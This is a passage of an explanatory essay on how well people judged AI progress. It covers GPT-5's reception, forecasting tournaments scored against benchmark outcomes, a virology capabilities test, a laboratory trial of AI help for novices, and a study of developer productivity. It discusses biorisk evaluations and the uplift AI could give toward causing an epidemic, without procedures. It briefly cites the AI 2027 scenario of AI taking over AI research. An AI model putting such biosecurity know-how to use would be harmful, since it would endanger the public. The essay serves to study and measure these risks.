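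The improvements were mostly in programming, mathematics and science. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a January 2025 essay by Obsolete's writer, made this argument. It said that models had gone from barely beating chance to outscoring experts on PhD-level science questions in about a year, and that most people would never notice because they never ask such questions. The writer had missed this progress himself in June 2024, when he wrote that there had been only marginal improvements since GPT-4 and predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint. He later withdrew the first claim, but GPT-5's reviews largely bore out his prediction.

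Business customers seem to have reacted differently from consumers. Altman claimed that traffic to OpenAI's API, the service through which companies build its models into their own software, doubled within 48 hours of the launch. No outsider has confirmed the figure, and an increase over two days could mostly reflect customers trying the new model out of curiosity.

Software security provides stronger evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of the rise may come from people searching harder, but security teams had much more work, which ordinary chatbot users never saw.

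The public also saw new capabilities later than the laboratories did. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos before its public release. Less than three weeks before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. The score came from an experimental model, and the company did not plan to release one that good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5 wasn't the strongest model OpenAI could build, either. Altman said the company was short of chips and had chosen a model that was cheap to run instead of another giant one.

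This gap probably explains less of the public's impression than the weaker models do. At 14 points a year, a laboratory three months ahead of its customers is ahead by 3.5 points. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant, both public, differed by 15 points.

### Where the disappointed users had a point

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the most careful argument for a slowdown, in the *New Yorker* and in an essay on his own site. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he attributes earlier leaps to pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Larger models trained on more text got better at nearly everything. He argues that these returns diminished after GPT-4, and companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He compares post-training to tuning a car when you can no longer build a faster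 one, and expects steady small improvements rather than large leaps.

The ECI supports the first half of this. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so the old method had become slow. Reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to post-training, improved more than twice as fast. It is harder to establish whether their gains were as broad as the earlier ones. Post-training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and benchmark designers favor such tasks for the same reason. The ECI is built from benchmarks, so it could overstate how much these gains helped a lawyer or a manager.

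Marcus, a committed critic, told Newport that he did not hear many companies saying the 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than the 2024 ones. Reliability could explain his impression. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the job 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the job 36% of the time, which triples its benchmark score but still leaves it useless to someone who needs the job done. At 99%, it completes the job 82% of the time. A commentator whom Zvi quotes thinks many uses of AI are stuck until rare errors disappear. If so, users would see little benefit for several releases and then a great deal at once.

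One of Newport's readers, a specialist with a doctorate, tried the reasoning version of GPT-5 on a puzzle from work. Despite the model's higher score on science questions, the reader found its answer possibly better than the old model's but still confident nonsense, and the model then gave invented references.

### After the launch

For three months after GPT-5's launch, the data seemed to support the sceptics. GPT-5 Pro raised the record by only 0.3 points in October 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scored 153.1 and was the first model whose entire 90% interval lay above GPT-5's score. Anyone following the index had to wait until then, 103 days after GPT-5's launch, for clear evidence that the frontier had moved again.

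More records followed in December, February, March and April, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. That is a gain of 12.5 points in ten months, or about 15 a year, in line with the trend before GPT-5. Epoch AI later found that AI had been improving about 90% faster since April 2024, 16 months before the headlines about a slowdown.

These scores refute the claim that capabilities had stalled, but they don't measure whether users' work got easier. Thirteen months after the launch, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that most people still found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many of the people building it feared it could destroy humanity.

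## Forecasting tournaments scored against what AI did

Forecasting tournaments require participants to record their expectations in advance, which few of the people who called GPT-5 a disappointment had done. Participants give probabilities for exact outcomes by stated dates, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Several tournaments and surveys asked about AI early enough for the answers to be scored now, and most participants underestimated its progress.

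### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants deliberated in four stages, with rewards both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers hoped the two groups would combine their knowledge and forecasting skill and agree on a shared estimate, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they mostly did not.

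By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
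| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One unlikely result proves little, as with Fermi's ten per cent, but here there are four. They were not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise every score at once. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. Even without independence, all four together cannot be more likely than the least likely one alone, so the superforecasters' figures imply at most a 2.3% chance of what happened.

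The experts did better on AI because they expected more of the technology, but the same tendency made them less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

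Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. This is less damning than it sounds, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

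The institute also wanted to learn whether good short-term forecasters hold a particular view of long-term risk, and found that they don't. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. But the resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, so they are an imprecise test of judgement about AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

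### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

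In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected faster progress, with a score of at least 60% by 2030.

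However, the score comes from very few problems. A reader commented on the institute's post that the test set had only 15, and that each of the four best models had solved one when the institute asked the question. A forecast of 14% therefore meant solving two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Because the set is so small, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The earlier models had together solved three of the problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. But later results make it unlikely that GPT-5.2 beat the forecast by luck. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a panel member's review of forecasts, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

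Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the 50% version. When the survey began, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

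The horizon would have to double about every seven months to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the rest of the year. That is close to the pace of the 50% horizon between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Todd forecast six hours, which implies a doubling about every four months. He says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they turned out too low. He had stopped doing this by the end of the year.

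The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would have to double only once every two to three years to reach eight hours by 2030. Medians from two questions might not reflect any one person's view, but the typical expert seems to have expected a sharp slowdown.

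Experts also underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. They expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the public expected 50%, but by Todd's count it had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had settled only one of these seven famous problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Confirming this could take years, so the forecast has not clearly resolved. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, so he was wrong too if the proof holds.

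It is less certain that the panel underestimated AI use at work. Most members expected people to use AI for 4% of their work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues showed respondents a starting figure of 2%, which came from an early version of a paper. The later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, which is wider than the 1.7-point gap between the forecast and Todd's figure.

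Panel members have since raised their expectations. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts in the earlier tournament, rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

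### Vote shares reported as probabilities

The institute misreported one of LEAP's first results. Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would say at that time that each description best matched reality. Murphy and colleagues reported these percentages as probabilities, which made it seem that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

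*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer, "30%", as one who is 99% sure of it. An expert could also be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

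Connacher Murphy of the Forecasting Research Institute defended the design on the grounds that a question with a countable answer lets the organisers reward accuracy. But by early December 2025 the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it made the same change to the announcement after a blogger called titotal persuaded it to.

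Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. The question offered no scenario in which AI stagnates, which may have raised every answer. Murphy replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panel members thought this scenario had already arrived. Nobody can tell how much the wording mattered without a second version of the question that includes a lower option. But Bouchard goes too far in calling the slow scenario nearly AGI. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and in mathematics AI seems to have passed that level within a year.

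### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

People who expected rapid progress did much better at forecasting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting values below include results from OpenAI's o3, although some early respondents worked from lower figures.

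| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
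| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about mathematics and machine-learning research, but they overestimated AI's progress on software repairs and underestimated it on security. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risk to "high", which it did. Their largest miss was on revenue, partly because they started from an outdated figure. But even if they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many assumed would have given at most $19 billion, which was still too low.

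These forecasters predicted only a year ahead, which leaves less room for error than LEAP's questions about 2030. They also volunteered, mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Those who expected AGI before 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research, leading to runaway progress. Events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario, according to the group's own estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported by Todd. That put them two to five months behind after 16 months, when the update came out in August 2026. But revenue has exceeded the scenario, which has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion that month.

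That is a good grade, even allowing for the fact that the group graded itself. But it covers only the early part of the scenario. The runaway progress comes later, and small delays now are weak evidence about whether it will happen at all. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were also too optimistic, though not wildly so. Developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18 months.

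The forecasting website Metaculus has a more mixed record. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned AI forecasts from it. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. For each question, he calculated the share of the forecast probability that lay below the true value. If forecasts are unbiased, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions. They were when he pooled all the questions, because forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out.

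Prieto doubts that the overestimates have much to do with AI. Some of the hardware questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any half-year depends on conference deadlines. The overestimates are weak evidence that people exaggerated AI's progress, but they do suggest that these forecasters weren't pessimistic about everything connected with AI.

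The most recent large error in the other direction comes from a 2018 survey of the American public. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that Americans gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, decades before the experts' dates. In LEAP, the public usually expects slower progress than the experts do. This may not be a real reversal, because the questions and samples differ, but it is hard to describe the public as consistently too excited or too sceptical.

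### How the wording of a question moves the date

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. To keep people with strong views on AI from dominating the sample, the organisers obscured the topic in the invitations and paid respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The questions hardly changed between surveys, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes, which makes the effects of wording easy to see.

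Grace and her colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question defined it as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, which came after questions about particular jobs, was when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace regards these as two versions of one question. The median dates for tasks and occupations were 77 years apart in 2016 (2061 and 2138), 104 years apart in 2022 (2060 and 2164), and 69 years apart in 2023.

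The gaps are too large to take either date literally. The shift after ChatGPT is better evidence, because both dates moved earlier even though the wording stayed the same.

The format of a question also affects forecasts. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives an example from 2016. When Grace asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, the median answer was 2020. When she asked for the chance that it would do so by 2026, the answer was still 50%. The effect can be very large for rare events. Bouchard cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

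Alexander also scored the surveys on 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. The 2016 respondents appeared to do very well, predicting six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents did badly. By the time he wrote, AI had reached nine milestones, all sooner than they had predicted. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

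Some of the nine milestones had already been reached when the researchers answered. An AI had beaten champions at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, but the median answer was 2025. The respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so took the questions to mean something harder. But this can't explain their answers on five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which they had placed four to ten years away. Many published AI researchers seem not to have noticed results outside their own specialities, in the case of poker for three years.

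Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. The predicted years would have stayed the same between the two surveys if people held firm views about dates, and moved by six years if they always named the same delay; the median shift was three years. The 2016 panel may have succeeded partly because "about six years" happened to be right for many milestones then.

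### What forecasts can do for early detection

Even poor forecasts help detect capability shifts, because recording them lets us measure how surprising an outcome was. If a forecaster gave probability $p$ to what then happened, the surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is zero if they were certain and one if they gave it even odds. The surprise at the Olympiad gold medal was 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts.

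A large surprise can mean that AI sped up or that the forecaster was bad at forecasting. Comparing the result with a trend line helps distinguish the two. If a result beats the forecasts but lies on the trend, the forecasters were too cautious. If it also beats the trend, that suggests the pace has changed. Mythos Preview's time horizon nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast in May, but it would not have surprised anyone who had extended the faster trend seen since 2024.

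Ordinary forecasts are at best a rough guide to $f_0$, the results the CUSUM rule should expect without a change. One can estimate how strongly a result would point to a change by asking people in advance how it would alter their views. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot study of a possible threefold acceleration in AI progress. The median expert gave a 20.5% chance of such an acceleration if AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, and the median superforecaster gave 18%. They would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many expected AI to master those by 2027 anyway.

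AI passed the human baseline on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, with a score of 1.13. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 1.1, so the result was no reason to revise anyone's view of the pace of AI progress.

Agreeing on the evidence in advance can also make disputes about AI easier to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the *AI 2027* group said it would expect powerful AI much sooner if the doubling time of METR's time horizon were very obviously shrinking.

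Forecasts go out of date quickly, and good ones have been expensive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a superforecasting team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. AI could soon remove this obstacle and let anyone following the field get a fresh forecast before each new model. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year before that win, it did significantly worse on questions about how one result would change the odds of another than on ordinary forecasts.

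## A virology test that AI passed before experts expected

Most people in those tournaments misjudged how fast AI would improve. In a 2025 study of biological risk, experts made the more basic mistake of underestimating what AI could already do. They thought a certain result on a virology test was at least five years away, but existing models were already close to it, and a new model reached it within months.

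The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The biosecurity research organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. Biosecurity researchers watch the scores because advice that fixes a legitimate experiment could also help someone trying to start an epidemic.

### How the test compares models with specialists

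SecureBio developed the test's 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). Many of the questions came from practical problems in the virologists' own experiments, and the writers tried to avoid questions that a web search would easily answer. To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave specialists questions from their own subfields that they had not helped to write or review. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) adds that the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues.

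The specialists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary by the test's makers. The scoring makes this gap look larger than it is. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the true ones. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently, will get the whole question right $0.74^5$, or 22%, of the time. Someone with 85% accuracy per statement will score 44%. So o3 may have made a little over half as many mistakes as the specialists, which is impressive but doesn't mean it knew twice as much.

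Comparing o3 with each specialist on only the questions that person had answered avoids this problem. On this measure, o3 did better than 94% of the specialists. Among older models, o1 beat 89% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% and GPT-4o 53%. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, so AI may have overtaken the typical specialist up to 11 months before anyone published that finding. The test's makers acknowledge that this happened "many months before our evaluation could confirm it".

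In April 2026 SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every specialist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship, released to a few organisations that June. These scores are far enough below 100% that the test can still rank models, but there is no longer a higher human score to compare them with.

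### What the experts expected

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The researchers asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that risk.

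The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the VCT. Because the risk seemed to depend so much on this result, the researchers worked with SecureBio to compare models with the best of five teams of virologists, and found that o3 already matched it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* dates this result to April 2025. Most participants had not expected it until after 2030.

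The participants were forecasting a future event, since o3 reached this level a few months after they answered. But the models available by the end of 2024 already outscored between half and nine-tenths of individual specialists. Anyone who knew that would have had little reason to expect AI to need another five years to match a good team. The participants' forecasts make more sense if they greatly underestimated the models of the time.

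### Why specialists could miss it

SecureBio had not yet published any scores, so participants could not look up the answer and had to judge from their general impressions of AI. Most had probably not tried the newest models on difficult laboratory problems. A virologist who had given up on a chatbot a year earlier would have remembered its abilities accurately, but better models had since replaced it.

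Participants may also have overestimated how well the human experts would score. A "top team of virologists" sounds like a group that would get most questions right, and a specialist who finds bench problems manageable might not guess that her colleagues average 22% on this test. The superforecasters made the same mistake without specialist knowledge of virology, which suggests that both groups mainly lacked information about the models and the test.

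Later specialists could find it even harder to learn what models can do in this field, because some models refuse many questions on sensitive biology. SecureBio tests these models with certain filters switched off. On a related test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did very well on the ones it answered. Someone who saw mostly refusals could easily conclude that the model knew little.

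### Beginners in a laboratory

AI Frontiers called the VCT a reasonable proxy for useful skill in virology and claimed that public models with such skill "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude". It argued that only a few hundred people had trained in the best virology programmes, whereas hundreds of millions could use a chatbot. This argument assumes that a user gains most of the skill the model shows on the test.

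*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

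The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, and one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

Difficulty in using AI doesn't fully explain the result. Zhang and colleagues had people with little or no experience of complex biology answer VCT questions with or without similar models. They scored 27.7% with AI, above the specialists' average, and 5.1% without it. Only ten people did the written tasks, and they had no financial incentive to do well, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the scores suggest that a beginner can get good answers from a model when an expert has already written the question.

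At a laboratory bench, a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what matters, describe it, and then carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

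Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had AI lowered their estimates of how much it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial had only nine successes, too few to estimate the size of any effect on the main outcome precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate with the internet alone runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of beginners succeed with the internet alone, AI might reduce that to 1.6% or raise it to 17%.

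Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That doubling would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a change that would worry many biosecurity researchers.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group, but these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. When the researchers combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an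 interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial is even weaker evidence about how many people could complete a dangerous project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the work, so a complete project would be harder. But a determined person could spend more than eight weeks on it, and models have improved since. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if enough people tried.

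### Forecasts that were wrong in the other direction

Before the results came in, 77 people predicted the share of beginners who would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports their median forecasts.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
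| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These forecasters overestimated what beginners would achieve with AI, whereas experts in the earlier study had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test. The virologists were the least accurate, mainly because they expected the work to be much easier for beginners than it was. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

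Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than most people had expected. The AI group's success rate was clearly lower than expected, since a forecast of 27% implies about 21 successes and there were four. It is less clear that the effect of AI was smaller than expected. The overall forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The virologists' forecasts imply a factor of only 1.33, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks in their combined analysis. So although the virologists predicted the success rates least accurately, they may have had the best idea of how much AI would help.

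### From a test score to a level of risk

The experts in the 2025 survey thought a VCT score like o3's would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely. Yet the second group of forecasters, who answered after o3's score was public, put the risk at 0.3%, the same as the first group had without assuming any such advance. The two groups were mostly different people, and they answered slightly different questions. Some in the second group may not have known about the score, and others may have trusted safeguards, which the first group had thought could bring the risk back down to 0.4%. Even so, many of them seem to have found the score less alarming than the first group had said it would be.

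When 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. This small change was reasonable because the trial had too few successes to justify a large one.

SecureBio leaders Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, write that the connection between benchmark results and real-world risk "remains an open question". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to calculate common danger thresholds for AI companies from the harm that models could be expected to cause. They made an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biology too limited to support any number.

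AI Frontiers makes a good case for preparing before better evidence arrives. Building safeguards can take months, so a company that waits until somebody has demonstrated the danger will be too late. A test score can justify that preparation even if nobody knows how much the capability it measures raises the risk.

Trials are also slow. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026 and could report its VCT score, while Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published six months later. By the usual formula, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The forecasters expect little change if the trial is repeated using newer models, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

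## Software developers' estimates of their own speed with AI

The virology experts may have had little experience with the newest models, but software developers use AI at work every day and can still misjudge whether it makes them faster. In a 2025 study by METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by a fifth, but it had increased that time by about a fifth.

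### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited developers on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

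Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because the list came first, access to AI could not influence which tasks were included. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and each task took two hours on average.

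The researchers also offered economists and machine-learning experts money for accurate predictions of the result. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
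| The developers, forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but by chance the coin had put slightly harder tasks on the AI side. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the regression

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, $F$ is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation left over. The effect of AI is then $e^{\beta} - 1$, or 19%. The forecasts work as a measure of difficulty because the developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They knew their work well and still got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

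The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it only just excludes zero. It is much more certain that the developers misjudged the effect. Even if AI had slowed them by only 2%, their belief that it had saved 20% of their time would be wrong by 22 percentage points.

The developers also timed themselves, which could have biased the result. But when the researchers used the length of the screen recordings instead, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own times on the same tasks.

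### Why the developers were slower and didn't notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd line of code keeps an old feature working. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before discarding the code and solving it himself. The developers were also too optimistic about AI and may have used it where it didn't help. The evidence was unclear for ten other explanations and counted against six, including outdated models and cheating. These comparisons split a small sample into smaller groups, and the researchers call them speculative.

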